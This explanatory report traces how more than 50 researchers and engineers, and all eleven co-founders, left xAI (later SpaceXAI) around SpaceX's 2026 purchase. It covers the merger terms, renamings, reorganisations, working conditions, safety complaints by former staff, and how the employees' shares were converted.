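# The departure of more than 50 researchers and engineers from SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought xAI

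## How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI was an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk and 11 other people founded in 2023. Its main work was Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk also runs, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. In May The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the purchase. Much else was changing at the lab in those months: it had lost its independence, Musk was giving it a new name, and its new parent was preparing to list on the stock market.

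### From start-up to owner of X

Musk said he wanted xAI to build an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak", according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). The first Grok chatbot came out in November 2023. By the middle of March 2026, nine of the 11 co-founders besides Musk had left, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

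By then xAI had quite a few products. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, lists three tiers of Grok subscription for individuals, separate versions for businesses and governments, and an interface that lets outside programmers build Grok into their own software. It also lists Imagine, which generates pictures and video, and Grok Voice, which generates speech. All of these products depend on Colossus, the data centres xAI built in and around Memphis, Tennessee, to train its models.

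xAI also owned a social network. On 28 March 2025 it took over X, the former Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. The deal put a value of $33 billion on X, and it was all-stock, meaning that X's owners received shares in xAI and no cash changed hands. "xAI and X's futures are intertwined," Musk said at the time. The practical case for the deal was that X could supply Grok with a constant stream of fresh posts and with a very large audience. SpaceX puts it in much the same way in the prospectus, where it describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products.

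Anyone who bought xAI after March 2025 would therefore get an AI lab, a set of very large data centres and an advertising-funded social network. SpaceX reports the three together, so almost any later figure for the business combines them.

### The purchase by SpaceX

SpaceX paid in stock as well and did not publish the terms. In The Daily Star's *SpaceX acquires xAI*, a person familiar with the matter valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI investors would get 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash per share instead.

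Bloomberg reported a figure of $526.59 a share, which Gerut gives as the value of an xAI share. That looks like a mistake. The other numbers fit only if $526.59 was the price of a SpaceX share, since 0.1433 times $526.59 is $75.46, the cash price offered to the executives. SpaceX split its stock five for one on 4 May, so an old xAI share became about 0.72 of a SpaceX share. The conversion gave xAI employees who held shares a stake in SpaceX a few months before it went public.

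SpaceX and xAI agreed on the $250 billion price between themselves. Musk was chief executive of both, and neither traded on an exchange in February 2026. Ten months earlier, at the time of the X deal, xAI had valued itself at $80 billion. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX has revised its past accounts to include xAI and X, as though it had owned them before the purchase.

Musk has combined his companies' finances before. Tesla, his car company, bought SolarCity, a solar energy business that his cousins had founded and he chaired. In January 2026 Tesla revealed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI as part of a $20 billion funding round. Gerut points out that within days, Tesla's shareholders held preferred stock in a SpaceX subsidiary.

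Musk explained the merger as a way to power AI. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of electricity and cooling, and he argued that the Earth could not supply enough of either, even in the near term, without hardship for communities and the environment. Satellites get sunlight almost all the time and can radiate their heat into space, and SpaceX already builds both satellites and the rockets that launch them. According to this argument, putting the computers in orbit would let the company keep adding capacity without waiting for power stations. The plan Scientific American described would use as many as one million satellites.

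Musk estimated that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to do AI computing. SpaceX was more careful in its June 2026 prospectus, where it said it expects to begin putting AI computing satellites into orbit "as early as 2028". For both statements to hold, orbital computing would have to become the cheapest kind almost as soon as the first satellites were up. In February, Gerut called the concept "still unproven and largely theoretical".

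There was also a financial reason to merge, which seems at least as persuasive. AI labs need a great deal of money, and SpaceX was about to raise a lot. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, noted that Musk was joining the two companies ahead of what people expected to be a massive share sale. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise listed more funding for AI research first among the things the deal made possible. The two explanations are compatible, since orbital data centres would also need the money.

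Musk's post announcing the merger was about satellites, a Moon base and a civilisation on Mars. Gerut noticed that it did not mention Grok.

### The changes of name

The lab kept calling itself xAI for three months after the purchase. On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote on X that xAI would stop being a separate company and that "it will just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported the remark the next day. Also on 6 May, xAI posted a statement on its website under the new name about an agreement to give Anthropic, a rival AI company, access to Colossus 1, the older part of the Memphis complex.

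The new name became official only after Musk's post. SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June still uses "xAI" throughout for the legal entity, which had changed from X.AI Holdings Corp. to X.AI Holdings LLC with the merger. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company made the change official on 7 July, when its account on X announced the rebranding. Articles from the spring of 2026 therefore use both names for the same lab, sometimes on the same day.

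SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, between the announcement and the official change (Engadget, *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, 2026). According to the draft prospectus, SpaceX planned to offer about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, to raise roughly $75 billion before fees. Musk was to keep about 82% of the votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote him on how to run the company that owned Grok.

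The lab took another name in the autumn, for political reasons. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI, and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The lab renamed its X account within a week.

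SpaceX divides its business into three segments: Space, which is mostly launches; Connectivity, which is mostly the satellite internet service Starlink; and AI. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI segment was renamed "Super Intelligence" in the third-quarter results of 20 October. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026) traces the wording to SpaceX's own filing. SpaceX was not announcing a superintelligence in the sense long used by writers on AI, a machine far more capable than any human. The segment includes Grok and the researchers who train it, X, and the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Since August it has also included Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX bought.

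### Who does what in an AI lab

Producing a model like Grok takes several kinds of specialist, and the departures are hard to understand without knowing roughly what each one does. Job titles vary and roles overlap, but most large labs divide the work in about the same way.

The data team collects the web pages, books, computer code, pictures and recordings that the model will learn from. Most of its effort goes into discarding material. Engineers write programs that remove duplicates, spam and garbled text, and they test whether adding more of one kind of material, such as mathematics, makes a small trial model better or worse. The team may also hire people to write example answers or grade a model's answers.

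Pretraining comes next and is the largest and most expensive stage. The model learns from a very large body of data to predict text one small piece at a time. The pretraining team can be quite small given the money involved. It decides how big the model should be, how to arrange its internal parts and in what proportions to mix the data, then monitors a run that can occupy a whole data centre for weeks or months. A bad early decision may not become apparent until much of the computing time has been used.

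All of this work depends on infrastructure. One group of engineers builds and runs the data centre, including its processors, cables, storage, power and cooling. Another writes the software that spreads a single model over many thousands of processors and coordinates them. Some part of a cluster that large is nearly always failing, so the software has to save its progress and continue without the broken machine. Infrastructure engineers also manage inference, the running of a finished model for its users, which competes with training for processors.

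A freshly pretrained model can continue a text well but is poor at doing what someone asks. To make it useful, the post-training team first fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The team then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Post-training also shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how well it uses tools such as web search. It can improve a mediocre pretrained model a good deal, though a weak start still limits the result.

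The product team builds the app, the subscription and the interface for programmers that customers use. It is also the first to hear complaints when the model gets something wrong, and it passes them on to the other teams.

These stages depend on one another, so the number of people who left is a poor guide to the damage. A lab can probably replace five people who build its phone app by hiring, but five who ran its pretraining might take with them knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which settings failed in an earlier run and why.

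Labs also form teams around a particular ability, and these teams work across the stages. On 11 February 2026, nine days after the purchase, Musk told staff that he had reorganised xAI into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard. Macrohard was a project to build AI agents that could operate a computer and do the work of an entire software company. All four areas are named after something to sell. Pretraining, data and infrastructure are not listed as separate areas, although all four would have needed them.

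The coding team trained models to write and repair software, and built the tools programmers use to work with those models. Code suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Coding tools are also a large market. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate of $7.65 billion for 2025 and a projection of $22.2 billion for 2030. Macrohard, as an AI software company, also needed models that could write software.

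The voice team worked on what SpaceX calls Grok's "real-time speech engine". Spoken conversation is harder to get right than typed conversation because the system has to recognize words over background noise, detect when the speaker has finished or interrupted, and start answering within a fraction of a second. People find longer pauses awkward, so there is a trade-off between the speed and quality of an answer.

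World models, the least familiar of the three, learn to predict how a scene will change, much as language models learn to predict text. Given a few frames of video from a moving car and the information that the driver has turned the wheel left, a world model should produce the frames that follow. Unlike an ordinary video generator, which makes a clip and stops, it has to keep responding to what someone does inside the scene. This makes it useful for video games and for training robots in simulation before they work with real objects. Musk had announced in October 2025 that xAI was setting up a studio for AI-made games. His February plan did not include a separate area for world models. The closest of its four areas was Imagine, which also has to learn what moving things look like.

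## Who left, and what the figure of 50 counts

The people who left SpaceXAI in the spring of 2026 came from several of these teams. In May, Theo Wayt of The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left "through layoffs, firings and voluntary departures", citing several people with knowledge of the moves. That figure does not include Musk's 11 co-founders, all of whom also left.

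### What the number includes

The Information's opening paragraph counts layoffs, firings and voluntary departures together without giving a figure for each, so the total doesn't show how many of the more than 50 people chose to leave. Layoffs differ from firings in that they eliminate jobs, usually for reasons that have little to do with the people doing them.

Even a full breakdown of resignations and dismissals would leave some doubt, because people sometimes resign under pressure and still count as voluntary departures. In a February column for The Information, Wayt wrote that people tend to leave Musk's companies because he fires them or "makes their lives so miserable they quit".

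"More than 50" is a minimum. Wayt's sources would have known about departures among their own colleagues and prominent people elsewhere in the lab, but could easily have missed a junior engineer who left quietly. The count also does not subtract the people SpaceXAI hired over the same months.

Two earlier counts make a total above 50 by mid-May believable. On 11 February, *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks, based on employees' public posts. By mid-March, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left. The three counts measure different things, however. Nolan's misses anyone who left without announcing it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's omits junior engineers. Some of Nolan's six researchers may also have left just before the purchase, in which case The Information's total would exclude them.

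The total leaves out many others who stopped working for the lab. *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* (Orland, 2026) lists several executives who had left by early February, including general counsel Robert Keele, head of product engineering Haofei Wang, and chief financial officer Mike Liberatore, who stayed for 102 days. In September 2025, xAI reportedly laid off about 500 "AI tutors", who help train Grok. The count also ends in May, so it excludes the roughly 60 people on Grok Imagine whom the company laid off in November, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

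### How retellings changed it

Some articles that repeated The Information's figure misdescribed who left or why. Ashraf (2026) writes in the opening sentence of *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* that more than 50 people left "to join other tech firms", and the headline makes a similar claim. The second sentence corrects this by mentioning the layoffs and firings. Briefs (2026), a newsletter, wrote that the lab had "watched more than 50 researchers walk out the door", which omits the engineers and suggests that everyone resigned.

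Nothing in Ashraf's article supports the headline's suggestion that all 50 went to competitors. Meta had hired at least 11 people from the lab since February, Thinking Machines Lab at least seven, and Anthropic at least two since the start of the year. These minimums add up to 20, which is at most 40% of The Information's total even if all 20 are included in it. The actual number could be higher, and Ashraf adds that others joined different labs or started companies.

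The Information reported that the departures included both resignations to join rivals and dismissals, but the proportions are unknown. If most of the 50 left for rivals, that would suggest SpaceXAI could not keep people it wanted, whereas if management dismissed most of them, the figure would mainly reflect the company's decision to cut or replace staff.

### The co-founders

The co-founders' exits are much better documented and began almost two years before the purchase. Kyle Kosic, an engineer who worked on automation and on spreading computing over many machines, left in April 2024 and returned to OpenAI. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) broke the news only in late June, which may be why Nolan dates the move to the middle of the year. By one estimate, xAI then had around 100 employees.

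Christian Szegedy, a former Google engineer, followed in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, formerly of Google DeepMind, left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm focused on AI safety. Greg Yang, formerly of Microsoft, stepped back in January 2026 because of complications from chronic Lyme disease. All four had left by the time SpaceX bought the company.

Tony Wu announced his resignation on the night of 9–10 February, a week after the purchase. He had led the work on reasoning, and The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) adds that he was responsible for the foundation models, the large general models behind the products, and reported directly to Musk. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his exit late on 10 February. Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's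 parameters during training. In his farewell he predicted that self-improving AI systems could be running within twelve months and wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture".

The founding team had 12 members, including Musk, and half had left once Ba was gone. Wayt wrote that week that other senior people might follow the two, and some soon did.

Toby Pohlen took charge of Macrohard, the AI agent project, and left within weeks. His departure date is the least certain. Vucense, a website with a timeline of the exits, gives late February, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in mid-March, mentions only two co-founder exits in February, and Pohlen's would have been a third.

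Guodong Zhang, who oversaw image generation, announced on 12 March that he had left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Zihang Dai also left that month. *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), from the Chinese media outlet 字母榜, describes Zhang and Dai as the people in charge of Grok Code and Grok Imagine but does not specify who led which product, so Dai's exact job is unclear.

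The last two of the eleven to leave were Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Kroiss led the pretraining team, and his exit is probably the most serious of the eleven for developing new models. He told people in March that he was leaving. Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). He had been a technical programme manager on Tesla's autonomous driving team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, and at the lab he was a close aide who reported directly to Musk.

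Four co-founders left in the 21 months from April 2024 to January 2026, and seven more left in less than seven weeks after Wu's announcement. The purchase cannot explain why the exits started, but they became far more frequent after it. If The Information's total excludes all seven, as its wording implies, the lab lost more than 57 people from its founding and technical staff between February and mid-May.

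The published accounts do not establish that all the co-founders chose to leave, though The Next Web wrote that they had. Yang was ill, and Musk has presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation.

### The team leaders below them

Another group of senior people left in the first half of May. According to Ashraf's summary of The Information's report, they led the teams working on coding, world models and Grok voice. Ashraf does not name them.

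Other reports name a few departing employees below the rank of co-founder, but don't identify them as heads of those three teams. Hang Gao, a member of the technical staff, announced his departure in early February, and Nolan includes him in her count. Bloomberg's account of the March exits mentions Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang.

The team leaders' exits look worse beside Musk's February plan for four areas, because in about three months each area lost the person in charge of it or of an important part of it. Macrohard lost Pohlen within weeks, Imagine lost Zhang in March, and the leaders of the coding and voice teams left in May. Coding may have lost two leaders, since 字母榜 reports that Zhang and Dai ran Grok Code until March.

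A new leader can take over an otherwise intact team, and many experienced people stayed. In mid-June, 字母榜 named seven core engineers who were still at the lab, including Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Bill Yuchen Lin.

### Fifty out of how many?

Ashraf also relays a figure of about 200 researchers at the lab in late 2025. By that figure, the 50 departures amount to a quarter of SpaceXAI's researchers, lost in the 101 days between the purchase on 2 February and Ashraf's article on 14 May.

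The figures of 50 and 200 may describe different groups, because the 50 include engineers and the 200 may not. If 20 of the 50 were engineers and the 200 were all researchers, then 30 of the 200 researchers left, or 15%. All 50 could instead be compared with the total number of researchers and engineers, but nobody has published the number of engineers. If there were 100 engineers, the share would be 17%, and if there were 200, it would be 12.5%.

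Other corrections raise the share. More than 50 people left, but the exact number is unknown. If the 200 included the seven co-founders who left after the purchase, adding them to the departures gives 57 out of 200, or 28.5%.

Orland reports that xAI had 1,200 employees in March 2025, of whom 900 were AI tutors. Fifty departures from the remaining 300 would again be 17%. This is only a rough check, because the headcount is almost a year too old and the 300 included people who worked mainly on X as well as the AI engineers.

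Comparing the 50 departed model builders with the whole workforce understates the loss, because much of the workforce is tutors, who could not readily have taken over the model builders' work. If nothing else had changed, the layoffs of September 2025 would have left about 700 employees, hundreds of them tutors. In June 2026 the tutoring team still included "hundreds of experts," according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

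The staff section of SpaceX's prospectus gives a total of more than 22,000 full-time employees on 31 March 2026 but no separate number for AI, so the prospectus does not settle the matter.

| Group compared with the 50 leavers | Size | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers in late 2025 (Ashraf) | 200 | 25% |
| Those researchers plus an assumed 100 engineers | 300 | 17% |
| Those researchers plus an assumed 200 engineers | 400 | 12.5% |
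| All staff except AI tutors, March 2025 (Orland) | 300 | 17% |
| All staff after the tutor layoffs, by subtraction (Orland) | 700 | 7% |
| All full-time employees of SpaceX, March 2026 | 22,000 | 0.2% |

The most reasonable estimate seems to be that between an eighth and a quarter of the people who build the models left. It rests on one secondhand figure and a guess about the engineers, so it could well be wrong.

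It is harder to say whether that is a lot for an AI lab. Nolan wrote in February that high turnover had become common in the industry, as researchers often moved to rivals or started companies, but that the scale of the exits at Musk's lab was unusual. She gave no figure for any other lab, and she was then judging from eight recent departures.

Companies usually state turnover per year, which also makes the comparison harder. If SpaceXAI had kept losing a quarter of its remaining researchers every 101 days, only about 35% of the original group would have been left after a year. But layoffs tend to come in bursts, so a rate from one turbulent spring is likely to exaggerate the yearly loss. A fair comparison would need another lab's figures for technical staff alone, with dismissals included, preferably from a period just after a takeover.

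## Dismissals, deadlines and working hours

Musk attributed the departures to the lab's reorganisation. Former employees spoke more about long hours, rushed work and doubts about what they were building. Several of them had left before SpaceX bought the lab, so they are not among the more than 50, and their accounts describe the lab before the purchase.

### The February reorganisation

On the evening of 10 February, Ba's last day, Musk told an all-staff meeting that the company was reorganising. He said that some people are "better suited for the early stages" of a company than for later ones, according to The New York Times, as cited in FOX 41 Yakima's *xAI sees key staff exits, Musk promises moon factories*. Bloomberg reports that Musk presented the four new areas a day later, so either he held two meetings or one of the dates is wrong.

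Reuters reporters Babu and Hu named the people who would run the four areas. Aman Madaan would lead Grok's main model and its voice products. Three co-founders would lead the others, with Manuel Kroiss in charge of coding models and machine-learning infrastructure, Guodong Zhang in charge of Imagine, and Toby Pohlen in charge of Macrohard. Executives called coding a priority. Musk told staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," according to Bloomberg.

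He gave a fuller explanation in a post on X, which Gizmodo's *The Best Time to Leave xAI Is Before Joining* reproduces. He wrote that a fast-growing company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism", and that the change "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He added that the lab was hiring aggressively, and invited applications from anyone who liked the idea of "mass drivers on the Moon", electromagnetic catapults for launching cargo.

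"Parting ways" can mean a dismissal or a resignation, and Musk named nobody. He also wrote that the reorganisation had happened "a few days ago", possibly before Tony Wu announced his exit. If so, Wu and Ba may have left because of their roles in the new structure, or because they had none. Bloomberg, however, reported that Musk restructured after the two had left. Neither man is on the list of area heads, which is consistent with both accounts.

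Musk may have been unhappy with their work. In his column that week for The Information, Wayt mentioned his recent reporting on Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress. Electrek (2026) later wrote that Ba had resigned amid reported tensions over demands to improve the models. Neither account establishes whether Musk pushed Ba out or Ba left out of frustration.

### How Macrohard stalled

Macrohard, the AI agent project, is the clearest example of how the turnover affected a single team. Its name is a joke about Microsoft (Oreskovic, 2026, *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*).

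Two leaders of the Macrohard project left in February, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI*. Pohlen took over and left after 16 days. Sixteen days from 11 February is about the 27th, which supports the late-February date in Vucense's timeline. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the project was on "pause" by mid-March.

Business Insider found that nearly two dozen engineers had left Macrohard or moved to other teams, more than a dozen of them recently. Those who changed teams stayed at the lab, so they do not count toward The Information's total of more than 50 departures. Macrohard alone could still account for a noticeable part of that total.

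Pohlen's exit was probably not the only cause of the stall. Business Insider also describes trouble scaling the project and Musk's criticism of its progress, and people may have left because the work was going badly. Molla, in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, adds that the project appeared to be under a hiring freeze. A freeze seems at odds with Musk's promise to hire aggressively, and it would have made the departing engineers hard to replace.

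Macrohard also faced competition from inside Musk's companies. When Pohlen left, Tesla was developing its own agent, Digital Optimus, which Molla says handles information in real time, much as Tesla's driving software does. Macrohard, by contrast, trained its agent on screenshots. Such an agent receives a picture of the screen, chooses a click or keystroke, and waits for the next picture to see what happened. It can miss changes between pictures, and a long task takes many steps.

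On 11 March Musk announced that the two were one joint project, in which Grok would act as "the master conductor/navigator". Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) notes that in September 2024 he had said Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI". Musk also sent Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to reboot Macrohard, according to Curry's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (2026). The project survived, but at least four people had been in charge of it by mid-March.

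### The March rebuild

The day after the Macrohard announcement, and 38 days after SpaceX bought xAI, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He said Tesla had been through a similar process. This was at least the second time he had declared such a rebuild, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* (2026).

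Grok's weakness in coding seems to have been the immediate trigger. That week Musk told a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding", and staff also said it trailed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the leading tools at the time. Musk had also brought in "fixers", as the Financial Times called them, from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the lab. They dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), which relays the Financial Times report. This is the best evidence that some of the 50 were dismissed for poor performance, though no figure more exact than "several" is available.

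Zhang's exit was at least partly a dismissal too. He told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for the coding product's problems and relieved him of his main duties, according to two people familiar with the decision. This is puzzling, because the February plan gave coding to Kroiss. Perhaps the areas were divided less strictly in practice, since 字母榜 connects Zhang with Grok Code as well as Imagine.

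Accounts based on the same reporting also describe the departures differently. The Sun Daily reports in its headline that Musk ousted the founders, while Curry writes that Musk's criticism at a staff meeting led Zhang and Zihang Dai to resign. Both descriptions may be fair for Zhang, who resigned after losing his main duties. Dai's departure is less clear, and neither account gives a separate reason for it.

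The rebuild may have caused further departures that Musk did not want. Staff complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping the lab from reaching its potential, according to the Financial Times report. Some employees will tolerate a reorganisation if they expect it to end, but a second one began at SpaceXAI about a month after the first. The lab later made more cuts, laying off most of the Imagine team, according to The Information.

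### Working hours

Overwork is the most common explanation in the reporting. According to Ashraf, The Information described a culture of extreme overwork that likely contributed to the exits. The Financial Times wrote that researchers kept leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had made them better offers. Curry attributes a year of high turnover partly to very heavy workloads and a requirement to work in the office.

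A few people who left have spoken under their own names. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher, told NBC News that he had worked 12-hour days, according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026). He resigned just before SpaceX bought xAI, so he is not one of the more than 50 who left afterward, but his account is evidence about the working conditions.

Rich Zou left after three months and compared the atmosphere to a "warzone" in a LinkedIn post. The CSR Journal's *Employee Departs xAI After Three Months, Describes Workplace as a ‘Warzone’* reports that he found the work both demanding and exhilarating and still believed in the company's mission, but did not think he was growing professionally. He did not give the hours as his reason for leaving. The article also mentions another former employee who left because of exhaustion and dissatisfaction with the job.

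The co-founders did not complain about the hours in their farewells. In a post quoted by the Memphis Flyer, Wu wrote that he would miss "the people, the warrooms, and all those battles". Nolan reported that Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". Wu and Zou both used the language of war, Wu fondly and Zou with more mixed feelings, so there is probably little disagreement about how intense the place was.

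Farewell posts are weak evidence that someone was content. Most people leaving a well-known company want to stay on good terms with it, especially if they still own its shares. Anonymous former employees can be more frank, but readers can't tell how many there are or whether they have a grievance.

The long hours also began well before the purchase, and people who joined the lab around December 2025 probably expected them. That month, an xAI employee posted publicly about working 36 hours without sleep. *xAI employee works 36 hours without sleep, higher-ups mock work-life balance* (Saha, 2025) describes senior colleagues making fun of work-life balance and Musk laughing along.

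If the hours were already extreme in 2025, overwork is a poor explanation for why departures became so much more frequent in February, and something else must have changed. However, exhaustion builds up, and staff who had accepted the hours at a small independent company may have been less willing to work them at a large one, or once they knew when they might be able to sell their shares.

### Deadlines and shortcuts

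A more serious claim is that the pace damaged Grok. Briefs, citing The Information, reports that according to one source, Musk's timelines for training models were so tight that staff cut corners. Gizmodo's summary of a February report in The Verge says former employees also felt they were always catching up with other companies, which led to cut corners, burnout and a disregard for safety.

The two sets of interviews, three months apart, are better evidence than one, although the same person could have spoken to both outlets. Nolan also reported internal tensions over the pace of product development. The claim would be easier to judge if the sources had said which steps the staff skipped.

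Any lab short of time can filter its data less thoroughly, run fewer small trials before a large training run, or test the finished model for a few days instead of the planned weeks. Running fewer trials is probably the most expensive risk of the three, because a mistake can waste much of a training run. Cutting the testing saves time immediately, but users later encounter any faults it would have caught.

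The most specific complaint about safety comes from Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing the company in a California state court. Kim says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to put safety first while developing Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit in June. These are one side's allegations, and they concern a dismissal more than four months before the purchase, so Kim is not among the 50 either. If the allegations are true, they would help explain why colleagues who shared his concerns might have preferred to leave quietly.

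### Doubts about the lab's direction

One former employee told The Verge that many people at the lab had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, which relays these interviews, also quotes the complaint that the lab was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had shipped nothing fundamentally new.

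The last complaint could matter a lot to researchers who can choose between several labs. They may accept exhausting work if it leads to something nobody has done before, but may see less point in working as hard to reproduce what OpenAI released a few months earlier.

All of this was true, or at least arguable, before SpaceX bought the company. Kazemi is the only named person who connects his doubts to the merger. He said the major labs were now "building the exact same thing", and suggested the deal had led some employees to reconsider, because a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". His argument is partly about money, since slower growth would mean smaller gains on employees' shares, and partly about the parent company's priorities. At the February meeting, Musk talked about a factory on the Moon, which may have little appeal for someone who joined to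 train language models.

Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, wrote that the Anthropic deal of 6 May raised the question of whether Musk was leaving the race to build the most advanced models and turning to "neocloud" services, which rent computing power to AI companies. Researchers need that computing power for their own experiments, so they could reasonably take its sale to a competitor as a sign of the lab's priorities. But the deal came too late to explain most of the departures, unless staff knew about the negotiations. It best fits the departures of the coding, world model and voice leaders, who left in the first half of May, but Ashraf gives no individual reasons for their exits.

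### Did the rebuild require the exits?

Musk's explanation is credible. xAI grew from 12 founders to more than a thousand people in two years, and an excellent programmer in a group of 12 may be a poor manager of a large team. By March 2026 the lab had some of the largest data centres in the world but was still behind in coding. If computing power was not the problem, the obvious explanation was the organisation and its leaders.

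Musk could also argue that the lost knowledge was worth less than it seemed. If the old way of building Grok was wrong, losing some of the people who devised it matters less, and keeping them might have made change harder. He also had a replacement ready in at least one case, as the lab brought in two people from Cursor to work on coding on the day Zhang announced his exit. And his other companies have recovered from worse. The Next Web, which was sceptical of the rebuild, recalled that Tesla was months from insolvency when it launched the Model 3 and that SpaceX's first three rockets failed. Those recoveries are only a loose precedent, because they do not show whether replacing most of the senior staff would have helped.

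This explanation fits the people the auditors dismissed and anyone whose job disappeared in the reorganisation well, and it fits Zhang reasonably well. It fits much less well for the people who left before the merger, such as Kazemi and the first four co-founders, and for Zou, who says he chose to leave. It also doesn't easily explain the departures of people Musk had just put in charge.

| Area | Head named in February | What happened next |
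|---|---|---|
| Grok's main model and voice | Aman Madaan | Unclear; the leader of the voice team left in May, but Ashraf gives no name |
| Coding and machine learning infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss | Told people in March that he was leaving |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Announced his exit on 12 March, after 29 days |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | Left after 16 days |

Within seven weeks, at least three of the four heads had left or said they were leaving. The remark about early and later stages can't explain this, because Musk had chosen these people to run the later stage. He may have disliked their results and acted quickly, which would be in character and matches what the Financial Times reported about Zhang. But the exits would then be corrections to the February plan, which makes it hard to say the plan required them.

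Kroiss's exit is the hardest to explain as planned. Musk had put him in charge of the area that executives called a priority, and he also led pretraining, which any rebuild of Grok would need. He may have been partly blamed for the weakness in coding, but The Next Web reported only that he had told people he was leaving. Pohlen's exit does not look planned either, since the project he had just taken over was on pause about two weeks later.

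The team leaders who left in May are also hard to fit into this account, because Musk had apparently wanted them to stay, at least until the spring. Each had either stayed through both the February reorganisation and the March audit or taken over a team since then.

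## How shares and the stock market listing affected the decision to leave

The leaders of the coding, world model and voice teams left about a month before SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. Many people at the lab owned shares that would soon have a public price. Under the terms of the merger, nobody had to quit in order to sell, so being able to sell was not itself a reason to leave. But money may well have made leaving easier.

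### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

xAI's staff held shares in several forms. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to hand over a share later. A restricted share belongs to the employee from the start, but the company can take it back if he or she leaves too early. An option is the right to buy a share at a set price, and is worth using only if the market price is higher. All of these normally vest in stages.

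The ratio of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share applied to staff as well as investors. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract behind the purchase, what staff received depended on whether their awards had vested by 27 February. For each vested RSU, they could choose either 0.1433 of a SpaceX share or $75.46 in cash. Each unvested RSU became 0.1433 of a SpaceX RSU with the same vesting dates, and restricted shares also kept their vesting dates.

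SpaceX converted xAI options by multiplying the number of shares by 0.1433 and dividing the purchase price by the same figure. For example, an option on 1,000 xAI shares at $10 each became an option on 143 SpaceX shares at $69.79 each, so buying all of them still cost roughly $10,000. People with vested options could also take $75.46 a share in cash, minus the purchase price.

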